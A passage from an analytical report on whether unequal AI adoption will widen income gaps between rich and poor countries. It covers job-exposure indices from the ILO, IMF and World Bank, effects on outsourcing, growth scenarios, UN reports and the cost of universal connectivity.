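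The Sierra Leone trial is the best test so far of more recent models, and its effect was about the same as that of GPT-4 in Nigeria and smaller than Rori's in Ghana. This suggests that a stronger model will not automatically produce larger gains, but better models could still make a difference, because the subjects, schools, tests and hours of use all differed between the trials. The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro does not show whether the newer model helped, because every class using Gemini switched at the same time.

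None of these trials used a model released in 2026. The most direct test of newer models would give some participants an older model and others a newer one, with the same training and support. CGD suggests a related design, in which one group gets the best available tool and another gets a cheaper version that a government could realistically provide to everyone. As more people start using chatbots on their own, such comparisons will become more useful than comparisons with a group that is supposed to have no AI.

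## What AI does to jobs in rich and poor countries

AI can also lower incomes by replacing workers. If it did so mainly in rich countries, unequal use of AI could narrow the income gap between countries instead of widening it. Economists have therefore tried to estimate how many jobs AI could affect in each country, and whether it would help those workers or replace them.

Most estimates start from exposure, the degree to which AI could perform or assist the tasks of a job. Typists have high exposure, for example, and bricklayers have almost none. Exposure alone doesn't show whether a worker gains or loses, so economists also estimate complementarity, which is high where AI is likely to assist a worker and low where it is likely to replace one. Judges and typists both work mainly with text, and AI could do much of either job. But a judge has to take responsibility for the verdict, and most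 people would object to a machine sentencing them, so AI is more likely to help judges with research and drafting than to replace them. Neither constraint applies to typists, so they are more likely than judges to be replaced.

### Scoring a call-centre job

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and employment, publishes the most detailed global index of exposure to generative AI. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues built it with a Polish research institute and describe the method in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). They began with Poland's official list of occupations, which divides about 2,500 jobs into nearly 30,000 tasks. In a survey, 1,640 workers in Poland scored 2,861 of these tasks from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate them. Experts then reviewed 608 of the scores and corrected some heavily. For example, they cut the score for one welding task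 from 0.43 to 0.05 because a chatbot cannot weld. AI models then reconciled the workers' and experts' scores and used them to predict scores for all the other tasks, including those in the international classification of occupations.

That classification lists six tasks for "contact centre information clerks", who answer customers' questions by phone or online. The tasks include entering requests into a computer system and sending customers documents. The six tasks have an average score of 0.58, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary) of 0.06.

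The index puts exposed occupations into four "gradients". An occupation is in Gradient 4, the highest, if its average exposure is at least 0.6 and the average minus the standard deviation is at least 0.5. The second condition ensures that nearly all of the tasks are exposed, so little is left for a person to do. The clerks meet this condition, with 0.52, but their average is slightly below 0.6, so they are in Gradient 3. Telephone salespeople average 0.61 and are in Gradient 4.

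The difference between these two jobs is too small to mean much. Singulariki's *Contact Centre Information Clerks*, an unofficial display of the ILO's data, gives a score of 0.66 for sending documents to clients, but the final figure in the AI model's written explanation for that score is 0.56. Using the lower figure would reduce the clerks' average to about 0.56 and leave them in Gradient 3. An equal error in the other direction would put them almost exactly on the threshold for Gradient 4.

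The index gives every task equal weight, although a clerk may spend nearly the whole day on calls and only a few minutes sending documents. It also leaves out what the software costs and whether customers will accept it. A score of 0.58 therefore does not mean that AI can do 58 percent of clerks' work, or that 58 percent of clerks will lose their jobs.

The scores depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on the technology. Between 2023 and 2025, the clerks' average fell by 0.14 even though AI had improved, because the researchers decided they had overestimated how completely AI could take over clerical tasks. Scores for many digital jobs rose. Applications programmers average 0.57, about the same as clerks. The index describes AI at the start of 2025, and models have since become much better at programming, so this score is probably too low.

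### Why the estimates differ

In January 2024, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the best-known estimate, that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The figures are so high partly because the economists included all kinds of AI and counted an occupation as exposed if it ranked in the upper half of their exposure scale.

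The ILO counts only exposure to generative AI and uses stricter thresholds. In 2025, it estimated that 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones were exposed. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied the same index to employment data from 135 countries and found about 32 and 15 percent.

The World Bank divides exposed jobs into those at risk of automation and those that AI could make more productive. It estimates that 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries. The shares that AI could make more productive are closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 percent respectively. The Bank's report draws on the same index as the ILO, so its figures do not independently confirm the ILO's.

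The IMF had also split its estimate by complementarity, as slides from the IMF (2024) show, and the two splits look very different.

| Share of jobs | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF: AI more likely to assist | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| IMF: AI more likely to replace | 33% | 24% | 1.4 |
| World Bank: AI could raise productivity | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 |
| World Bank: at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |

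The IMF's figures for poorer countries cover emerging markets, while the World Bank's also include low-income countries, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the World Bank's figures, poorer countries avoid most of the risk and keep most of the potential gain, while in the IMF's they have less of both than rich countries, and the gap is somewhat larger for the gain than for the risk.

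The World Bank's more hopeful picture depends partly on which jobs count as improvable by AI. The ILO's lower gradients include shop assistants, market traders and taxi and van drivers, who make up a large share of workers in many poor countries. A van driver might use a chatbot to plan a route or write to a customer, but would probably gain far less than an accountant. Counting the two jobs equally makes rich and poor countries look more alike in their potential to gain from AI than they are.

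Exposure figures for poor countries may also be too high because the same job title can describe different work. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues assumed in their index that a clerk in Ghana does the same tasks as a clerk in Japan. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in poorer countries did less analysis and more manual and routine work, even in highly exposed occupations. Adjusting for this markedly lowered the exposure estimates for countries such as Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka. But many of the surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, and office work there has probably become more digital since.

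The IMF's newest work on job vacancies, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that the spread of AI skills was linked to lower employment in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, which is a particular problem for young people. One in ten vacancies in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with one in 20 in emerging markets, according to a summary of the IMF's analysis in the *Policy Economic Report* (2026) from FIPI, an Indian petroleum industry body. More than half of this demand is for IT skills. So although poorer countries have fewer jobs for AI to replace, AI is also creating fewer new ones there.

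### What employers expect by 2030

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projects that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net increase of 78 million. These figures cover every major trend that employers expect to matter, including ageing populations, climate policy, trade disputes and the rising cost of living, although people often quote them as a forecast of AI's effects. The report projects that AI and information processing alone will create about 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million.

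The Forum based its projections on a survey of more than 1,000 employers with 14 million workers between them. Managers know their own hiring plans, but they can easily misjudge a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A survey of large employers is also of very little use for predicting how AI will affect most workers in poor countries. The World Bank reports that in low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

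The employers also expected 39 percent of workers' core skills to change by 2030. This forecast concerns the content of jobs, not their number. A bookkeeper, for example, might keep the job but have to learn to check an AI system's entries.

### Protection or missed gains

Low exposure to AI could protect jobs in poorer countries, where most people work in farming, construction, street trading and other jobs that a chatbot cannot do. Low wages give some further protection. Shops there rarely install automated checkouts, for example, because cashiers cost less than the sensors and software.

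Early data on vacancies fit this view. A study reported by the World Bank used online job postings from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 to compare jobs more replaceable by AI with other jobs. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, postings for the more replaceable jobs fell sharply in high-income countries. In the other countries, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. But employers in poor countries advertise few of their jobs online, so the study could have missed losses in jobs that weren't advertised there.

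Low exposure can also mean that fewer workers stand to gain from AI, and poor internet access reduces their number further. In 49 countries with suitable data, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler counted 441.8 million jobs in the lower two gradients, where AI is more likely to help workers than replace them. Workers in 66.9 million of those jobs have no internet access. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. An earlier World Bank study, *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found that gaps in digital access held back up to half of the jobs in the region that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million.

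Workers whose jobs AI could replace are more likely to have internet access, since they mostly work in offices. In low-income countries, 72 percent of graduates whose jobs are at high risk of automation are already online. The losses could therefore arrive before the gains, which explains the paper's title. The figures are only a rough guide to internet access at work, because many of the surveys asked about access at home or private use. Some clerks have a connection only at the office, and some shop assistants who are online at home could not use AI at work.

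Both views can be true, because they concern different workers. A chatbot is unlikely to take work from a farmer in Mali but might take it from a clerk in the capital. Farmers and traders far outnumber clerks in most low-income countries, so low exposure to AI should limit total job losses there over the next few years. But UN News (2025) reports the ILO's warning that even small-scale automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where labour protections are weak. A clerk who loses a job in Mali may have to rely on relatives, whereas one in Germany can usually claim unemployment benefit.

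The protection may also be temporary, because it depends on AI remaining bad at physical tasks. In one World Bank scenario, AI becomes able to do manual work, and more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035. That result follows from an assumption about how quickly AI will spread to new occupations, so it is not a forecast.

### Call centres and outsourced programming

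Development economists worry most about exported office work. Companies in rich countries pay people in the Philippines, India and elsewhere to answer customers' calls, process invoices and write software. The World Bank estimates that the Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people.

The usual protections do not work well for these jobs. A shop in Manila may be slow to adopt AI because of its cost or a poor connection, but an American bank served by a Manila call centre can decide to use AI and has the money, data and engineers to do it. Cheap labour also offers less protection, because software can answer routine questions at very little cost per conversation. The poorer country can therefore lose jobs when companies in a richer one adopt AI, even if hardly anyone at home uses it.

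Total employment has kept growing so far. The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, counted about 1.82 million workers at the end of 2024 under a broader definition that includes IT services, and expected about 1.9 million by the end of 2025. Its Indian counterpart, Nasscom, estimated that India's technology industry added 126,000 jobs in the financial year to March 2025, bringing the total to 5.8 million. However, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2 percent of its staff, roughly 12,000 people. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI productivity gains were the reason.

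Problems are slow to show up in totals like these, because a company can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Hiring data look worse. The World Bank analysed job postings from more than 196,000 firms in South Asia up to early 2025. Monthly postings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that were most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. The average effect was much smaller. The release of ChatGPT reduced postings by 1.6 percent at a firm with fairly high exposure, relative to one with fairly low exposure. The effect was larger at the local branches of multinational companies, which can move work between countries more easily than local firms.

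The timing makes these results harder to interpret. ChatGPT came out as the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom was ending and interest rates were rising. Software and IT firms are among the most exposed to AI, so some of the fall in their postings might have happened without it. AI replacing offshore work could explain the difference between multinationals and local firms, but so could budget cuts at foreign companies.

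The largest falls are in freelance work. In a 2025 study cited by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, Betai and Chen examined a large online marketplace where clients, mostly in rich countries, hire freelancers, mostly in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 percent and the total value of contracts by 48 percent. A fairly small group of freelancers moved into more complex and better-paid work.

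AI probably affects freelancers earlier and more strongly than call-centre staff. Someone who used to pay for a translation or a product description can switch to a chatbot the same day. A bank that outsources its call centre has to wait for the contract to expire, connect the AI to its account records, and accept the blame if the AI gives customers wrong information. The marketplace figures are therefore a poor estimate of the effect on outsourcing as a whole, though they could be an early sign of what will happen to its simpler tasks.

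### When AI helps the people in these jobs

AI can reduce the number of call-centre jobs by making each worker more productive, even if it cannot replace any of them outright. In one study that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by 15 percent. If every outsourcing worker in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive and the amount of work stayed the same, the industry would need about 13 percent fewer people, a loss of about 170,000 of its 1.3 million jobs. If lower costs brought in 15 percent more work, it would need as many people as before.

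Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues cite bank tellers as a hopeful precedent. Cash machines took over much of tellers' routine work in the 1990s, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and needed more tellers, who spent more of their time advising customers. Outsourcing could follow this path only if clients wanted much more of the service once it became cheaper. This seems more likely for software than for calls about lost bank cards, since many firms want programs they cannot afford.

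AI could also make services easier to trade. Good machine translation would let a worker who speaks little English serve American customers, which could open the market to countries that have never had a large outsourcing industry. It would also weaken one of the Philippines' main advantages, its many fluent English speakers. The World Bank cites some studies that found AI increased offshoring overall, some that found no measurable effect, and some that found a decrease on online platforms.

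A programmer in India may fare better than a call-centre clerk in Manila, even though their jobs have similar exposure scores. AI lets a small team build products that once took a large one, so some programmers who lose outsourced work could write software for local hospitals, shops or farms. But they would need customers who could pay, and an Indian clinic usually has a much smaller budget than an American insurer. The newest programmers will probably struggle most, because outsourcing companies have traditionally trained recruits on the simple coding and testing that AI now does well.

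### Jobs that may never appear

These industries matter more than their size suggests. In Kenya, IT, finance and professional services accounted for 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports. Youth unemployment is above 25 percent in some countries in their region, and many of the unemployed are educated. Losing a few tens of thousands of office jobs would barely change total employment in such a country, but it could remove much of the work open to new graduates.

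Women could lose more than men. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs are in Gradient 4, compared with 3.5 percent of men's, mainly because women hold most clerical jobs. The difference is much smaller in low-income countries, where few people of either sex work in offices. But clerical work helped many women into paid employment as today's rich countries developed, and AI could do much of that work before poorer countries create those jobs.

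Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which countries start losing factory jobs before they become rich. The bypass is a prediction, and countries might still develop other kinds of office work. It would be hard to detect in employment statistics, because people who would otherwise have become clerks or junior programmers would not be counted as having lost those jobs.

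## Whether unequal AI widens inequality between countries

The warning's fourth premise is that countries left out of AI do not catch up in other ways. If all four premises hold, inequality between countries should grow. Both the premise and the conclusion concern the long run, so economists cannot yet check them against data and rely instead on models, the history of earlier technologies and early signs of who benefits. Most economists expect rich countries to gain more from AI, at least at first, but that alone would not make the world more unequal than it is today.

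### Counting people or counting countries

Between-country inequality is the part of world income inequality that comes from differences in average income between countries. To calculate it, statisticians treat everyone as earning their country's average income and measure the inequality that remains. This method weights each country by its population. The alternative is to weight all countries equally, so that Malawi counts as much as India.

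The two methods can give opposite answers. In a hypothetical world of four countries, 10 percent of people live in a rich country with an average income of 50,000 dollars, 80 percent live in a large country with 5,000, and 5 percent live in each of two small countries with 1,000. Over a generation, average income rises by half in the rich country, triples in the large one and stays the same in the two small ones.

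The mean log deviation, a common measure of inequality between countries, is the average of ln(μ/y), where y is a country's average income and μ is the mean of those incomes. It is zero if all countries have the same average income, and it rises as their incomes move apart. It falls from 0.53 to 0.38 when countries are weighted by population, because most people now live in a country that is closer to the rich one. But it rises from 1.28 to 1.38 when each country counts equally, because half of the countries have fallen further behind.

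Between-country inequality has fallen a great deal since about 1990 when countries are weighted by population, mainly because China and later India grew quickly. When each country counts equally, inequality rose in the 1980s and 1990s, when many African, Latin American and formerly communist economies stagnated or shrank, and it has fallen only modestly since about 2000. China's average income, adjusted for prices, is now around the world average, so its growth no longer reduces the weighted measure much. Further reductions depend more on growth in India, Pakistan, Nigeria and other large countries that are still poor.

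According to the Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution*, global inequality is nearly twice what it was in the early 1800s. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) puts Britain's income per person at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times Mali's today. A difference in growth of only 0.7 percentage points a year would produce that change over two centuries, so even a small growth advantage from AI could matter if it lasted.

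Poorer countries might not catch up with richer ones even without AI. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported a World Bank forecast that growth in developing economies would slow to 3.6 percent in 2026, with income per person growing at its slowest rate since the pandemic.

### Wider than today, or wider than without AI

Suppose average income is $50,000 in a rich country and grows by 2 percent a year, while in a poor country it is $5,000 and grows by 4 percent. The ratio between them after t years is 10 × (1.02/1.04)^t, so it falls from 10 to about 6.8 after 20 years. Now suppose AI adds one percentage point to the rich country's annual growth and 0.3 points to the poor country's.

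| | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10 | $45,000 |
| In 20 years, without AI | $74,300 | $11,000 | 6.8 | $63,300 |
| In 20 years, with AI | $90,300 | $11,600 | 7.8 | $78,700 |

AI makes the poor country about 6 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. It also slows the country's catch-up, so the ratio of rich to poor incomes is higher than it would have been without AI, but still lower than today. The gap in dollars grows with or without AI, because 2 percent growth on $50,000 adds five times as much as 4 percent growth on $5,000.

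"Widen" can therefore mean wider than today or wider than in a world without AI. In EconoTimes's report of his warning, Lamanauskas did not specify which he meant. The second claim is much easier to support. In this example, the ratio would rise above today's level only if AI raised the rich country's growth by over two percentage points more than the poor country's.

Most estimates are well below that, but some people expect far more from AI. Coefficient Giving points out that investors are betting trillions of dollars on AI, and that growth in the leading economies would probably have to accelerate sharply for those bets to pay off. If the rich country's growth rose to 5 percent while the poor country's stayed at 4, the ratio would reach about 12 after 20 years.

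The World Bank cites estimates that fall between these cases. In the most optimistic estimate, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

These rates are for whole economies, and populations grow faster in developing countries. If the difference in population growth is 0.8 points, the lead in income per person falls from 2.1 points to 0.5. The income ratio halves in about 33 years at the first rate and in nearly 140 at the second. The scenario covers the 2020s, most of which have passed, so it is more useful as an illustration than a forecast.

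### How AI could push incomes apart

The World Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries, mainly because richer countries adopt it sooner and use it more. It estimates that the share of people using ChatGPT in 2025 was 24 percentage points higher in high-income countries than in the rest of the world. In its baseline scenario, the gap in AI adoption grows to 46 points by 2035.

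That scenario assumes that AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, as the internet did, and reaches 95 percent of people in high-income countries and 75 percent elsewhere by 2055. The gap would then be 20 percentage points, smaller than today's, so the widening is temporary under the Bank's assumptions. A lead of two or three decades could still have lasting effects if early users built new industries on it. The Bank estimates that AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to slower adoption and one-third to the kinds of jobs people do.

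If a Kenyan bank pays an American company a million dollars a year for an AI service that is worth 1.5 million to the bank, Kenya gains half a million. Most of the million goes to the provider, chipmakers and other suppliers, and their shareholders, few of whom are Kenyan. Kenya is better off, but the income gap between the two countries may still grow. If competition cut the price to 200,000 dollars, Kenya would keep 1.3 million. How much of the benefit Kenya keeps therefore depends on how much market power the AI companies have.

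Some evidence suggests that AI shifts income towards the owners of capital. The World Bank cites a study of European regions that found that a doubling of AI innovation reduced workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent. The effect is small, and the study covers regions that develop AI, so it is only indirect evidence about countries that buy it.

Many countries have grown richer by using low wages to attract factories and, more recently, call centres. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could reverse these gains. They expect it to reduce demand for labour and natural resources, which developing countries have in abundance, and to create markets in which a few firms, mostly in rich countries, take most of the profit.

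Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, built a deliberately simple model of this process, with one advanced and one developing country that differ only in productivity. The model represents AI as increasingly productive "robots", a type of capital that can closely replace workers.

The advanced country gains more because wages are higher there. If a robot costs $4,000 a year and can replace one worker, an employer who pays $40,000 in wages saves $36,000 by buying it, while an employer who pays $3,000 has no reason to buy it. If the price falls to $2,000, both employers buy robots, but the first saves $38,000 per worker and the second only $1,000.

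In the model, investors respond by moving capital to the rich country, where robots are more profitable, and output in the developing country falls for a time. This flow is "uphill" because economists would normally expect capital to move from rich countries, where it is plentiful, to poor ones, where it is scarce. Alonso and colleagues also consider robots that replace only unskilled workers. In that case, the developing country's exports may lose value relative to its imports, and its output may fall permanently.

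Of the three mechanisms, only this one could easily leave a poor country worse off in absolute terms. It is also the most speculative for the poorest countries, where most people do manual work that today's chatbots cannot. The decline in outsourced freelance work may be an early example, but it affects a small share of workers. The model would matter more if robots became cheap and capable enough to sew clothes or assemble electronics. The World Bank warns that this could make it harder to create factory jobs by exporting cheap goods.

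### The IMF's estimate

The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy to estimate how much AI would add to output in different regions. It treats AI as a gain in productivity and does not model AI replacing workers.

The study assumes that AI would raise productivity in the United States over ten years by 1.5 percent in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high case. It then adjusts this gain for each region according to three factors: exposure (the share of jobs that AI could affect), preparedness (an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and access to AI technology. The main scenarios assume that every country has full access. The preparedness index is 0.77 for the United States and 0.35 for the low-income group, so a country with the same exposure as the United States but low-income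 preparedness would get 0.35/0.77, or about 45 percent, of the American productivity gain.

| Addition to output after ten years | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging markets, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
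| Low-income group | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, but the effect on relative incomes is small. If American income starts at 50 times that of a poor country, these gains raise the ratio to 51.3 after ten years in the high case. That is a growth difference of about 0.26 percentage points a year, a little over a third of the average rate at which Britain's income outgrew Mali's.

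In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues assumed that access to AI technology was halved in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, as export restrictions might do. This cut those countries' gains by about one percentage point on average and left the American gain more than three times that of the low-income group. In a third scenario, poorer countries became as well prepared for AI as the best performer in their group. The differences between regions shrank but did not disappear.

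The model is more useful for judging the size of the divergence than its direction. It assumes that productivity gains are proportional to exposure and preparedness, and poor countries score lower on both, so they were bound to get a smaller boost. The main reason to expect the opposite result is that AI could help more where experts are scarce, but Cerutti and colleagues did not give those places extra weight.

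The model also omits profits that flow abroad to foreign owners, and including them would probably increase the gap. The name "low-income group" is misleading too, because the group includes Bangladesh, Nigeria, Cambodia and Senegal, which the World Bank has recently classed as lower-middle-income. Malawi and most of the poorest countries are in the "rest of the world", where the estimated gain is smallest.

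The assumed productivity gains may be too low, because they date from April 2025 and AI has improved quickly since. Larger gains would increase the divergence. If every region gained five times as much as in the high case, the ratio would rise from 50 to about 56.

The income gap between rich and poor countries would grow less when measured at market exchange rates than when adjusted for prices in each country, because AI raises productivity in local services, such as healthcare and education, by more in rich countries than in poor ones. These services become relatively cheaper in rich countries, and the dollar loses some of its real value against poorer countries' currencies.

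### What UN bodies argue

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in a December 2025 report that AI could cause a "Next Great Divergence", like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. It argues that countries start from very different positions in electricity, connectivity, skills and computing power, so the same technology will help some much more than others. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, but the UNDP says the conclusions apply worldwide.

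UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. But if those countries have about 6.8 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, roughly 12 percent of their population uses AI, compared with 26 percent in rich countries. UNDP also reports that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income countries.

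UNDP also estimates that AI could raise annual growth in the region by about two percentage points, according to Shafaq News' *AI shift threatens to create a new global divide, UN Warns* (2025). That is six or seven times the annual gain for emerging Asia in the IMF model's high case. If developing Asia achieved it and rich countries gained less, inequality between countries would fall. The UNDP report's case for divergence therefore depends on which countries gain, and the report notes that early gains have gone mostly to places such as Singapore, Japan and China.

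UNDP presents divergence as a risk that policy can prevent, and its regional chief economist is cautious about prediction. Schellekens (2025) opens *The Next Great Divergence*, a slide presentation of the findings, with a "humility check" about Thomas Edison's confident forecast that film would end reading.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* focuses on who produces AI. According to UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), UNCTAD projects that the AI market will be worth $4.8 trillion by 2033, about the size of Germany's economy. UNCTAD finds that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of private spending on research and development. UNCTAD also warns that automation could weaken economies that compete on low-cost labour.

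These figures are good evidence that the profits from AI will go to a few places. They are weaker evidence about incomes elsewhere, because market size measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Many countries benefit from air travel, for instance, even though few make aircraft engines.

In July 2026, the UN's 40-member independent scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report whose argument is closest to the idea of adverse incorporation. The panel writes that "Access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit," according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Countries that rely on foreign models and data centres may get access to AI but lose control over its standards, safeguards and how well it suits local needs.

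The panel supports this with evidence that AI companies are concentrated and that AI performs poorly in many languages. In one example, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors can be dangerous, but the panel's evidence is mostly about the quality of AI and who controls it, which is not enough on its own to predict incomes.

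### The case for convergence

Cheaper AI helps poorer users most, because richer ones could already afford it. A German hospital might pay $10 for an AI analysis of a scan, while a clinic in Malawi can afford only 50 cents. If the price drops from $5 to 20 cents, the hospital saves money, but the clinic gets a service it has never had. The World Bank reports that the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, though the cheapest models are usually older ones.

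Open-weight models increase competition because a company can build a service on one without paying its developer. Cerutti and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at comparatively low cost. They also mention M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which let people send and save money by phone in places that had never had bank branches. But the supply of free models may not last, because the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

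AI may also help less skilled people most. The World Bank cites a study in which an AI navigation system reduced the productivity gap between more and less skilled taxi drivers by 14 percent. If AI can substitute for training and experience, countries whose workers have less of both should gain more.

The trial with Kenyan business owners showed that this levelling effect is not universal. It may also narrow gaps between workers without narrowing gaps between countries. A new driver in Tokyo can use the same navigation system as one in Nairobi, so less skilled workers in rich countries would catch up too. If firms need good managers, reliable power and customers to benefit from AI, those that already have them may gain most. Studies in China found larger productivity gains at big and already productive firms.

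The strongest argument that AI could help poorer countries catch up is that it can supply expertise where experts are scarce, such as a diagnosis in a district without a radiologist. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of images raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 percent, according to the World Bank. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to increase their spending by up to a third and saved others as much as $560.

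Benefits like these may not show up in income statistics for a long time. A person who keeps their sight is much better off even if GDP hardly changes, so AI could narrow the gap in opportunities while the income gap stays the same or grows.

Businesses in poorer countries are also optimistic. In a World Bank survey, firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent within three years without extra staff, compared with 7 percent among American firms. But these are expectations, and the survey covered formal firms with at least five employees, which employ only a minority of workers in poor countries.

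A country can also profit from AI without using it much. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods in 2024, including chips, electronics and data centre equipment. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040 by making translation, customs clearance and logistics cheaper. But the leading developing-country exporters of AI goods so far are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country.

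The World Bank believes AI could bring developing countries enormous progress but will probably still increase inequality between countries. Both can happen if other countries progress faster. The Bank expects the largest gains where electricity, internet access, local data, skills and institutions are in place. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68 percent lacked consistent internet access. Nearly 90 percent of ten-year-olds there could not read and understand a simple text.

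In a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view. They expect advanced economies to be better placed in the near term, with large differences among emerging markets, but think better preparation could support convergence in the long run.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

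In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies have spread between countries over the past two centuries. They distinguished how long a technology takes to reach a country (the adoption lag) from how much people there use it once it arrives (the intensity of use). For example, two countries may both have telephones, but one may have 50 lines per 100 people and the other only one line per 100.

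Over time, poor countries began adopting new technologies much sooner after rich ones did, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used those technologies grew. Comin and Mestieri found that long adoption lags explain a significant part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use explain the divergence in the twentieth. Because incomes diverged even as earlier technologies arrived faster and faster, the rapid arrival of ChatGPT in middle-income countries is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems.

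AI seems to be following this pattern so far. About one in five small formal firms in the six developing countries the World Bank surveyed uses an AI chatbot, compared with one in four in the United States. The gap is wider for more complex uses, such as agents and customised systems. In the first half of 2025, the share of online job advertisements mentioning AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

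Many poor countries caught up during the age of computers and the internet even though they used both less intensively than rich countries, so it is unclear from this history whether unequal AI will widen inequality between countries. China's growth depended on factories, migration to cities, investment and trade as well as on new technology. A country with strong growth from such sources could gain less from AI and still catch up, so the fourth premise could be false.

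AI is therefore most likely to widen the gap where incomes are barely catching up. India's income per person has been growing several percentage points faster than that of rich countries, so even the 1.6-point advantage for advanced economies in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario would only slow its progress. In many low-income countries, income per person has grown no faster than in rich ones, so the IMF model's quarter of a point a year would be enough to increase the ratio of rich-country to poor-country incomes. Inequality between countries could then rise if every country counts equally, but still fall if countries are weighted by population. However, the population is growing fastest in Africa, where most of the poorest countries are, so the weighted measure will increasingly depend on them too.

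## What closing the gap would take, and who would pay

The remedies address different premises of the warning. Networks, phones and computing power would make access more equal. Training and data in local languages would make use more equal, and training could also help people gain more from AI. Electricity, schools and clinics help people act on information from AI, and help poorer countries catch up even if AI has little effect. The costs range from about $100,000 for recording speech in one language to trillions of dollars for connecting everyone to the internet.

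### The cost of connecting everyone

The usual estimate of what it would cost to connect everyone to the internet by 2030, 2.6 to 2.8 trillion dollars, comes from ITU's *Connecting humanity action blueprint* (2025), which the agency published with Saudi Arabia's communications regulator.

| Component | Cost (billion dollars) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and other infrastructure | 1,460–1,710 | Download speeds of at least 20 megabits a second for 2.3 to 2.6 billion people |
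| Devices and service | 983 | Affordable smartphones, mobile data and home broadband for five years |
| Skills | 152 | Basic training for 1.2 billion people and further training for 311 million |
| Policy and regulation | 0.6 | New telecoms rules, at 1.2 to 8.4 million dollars per country |

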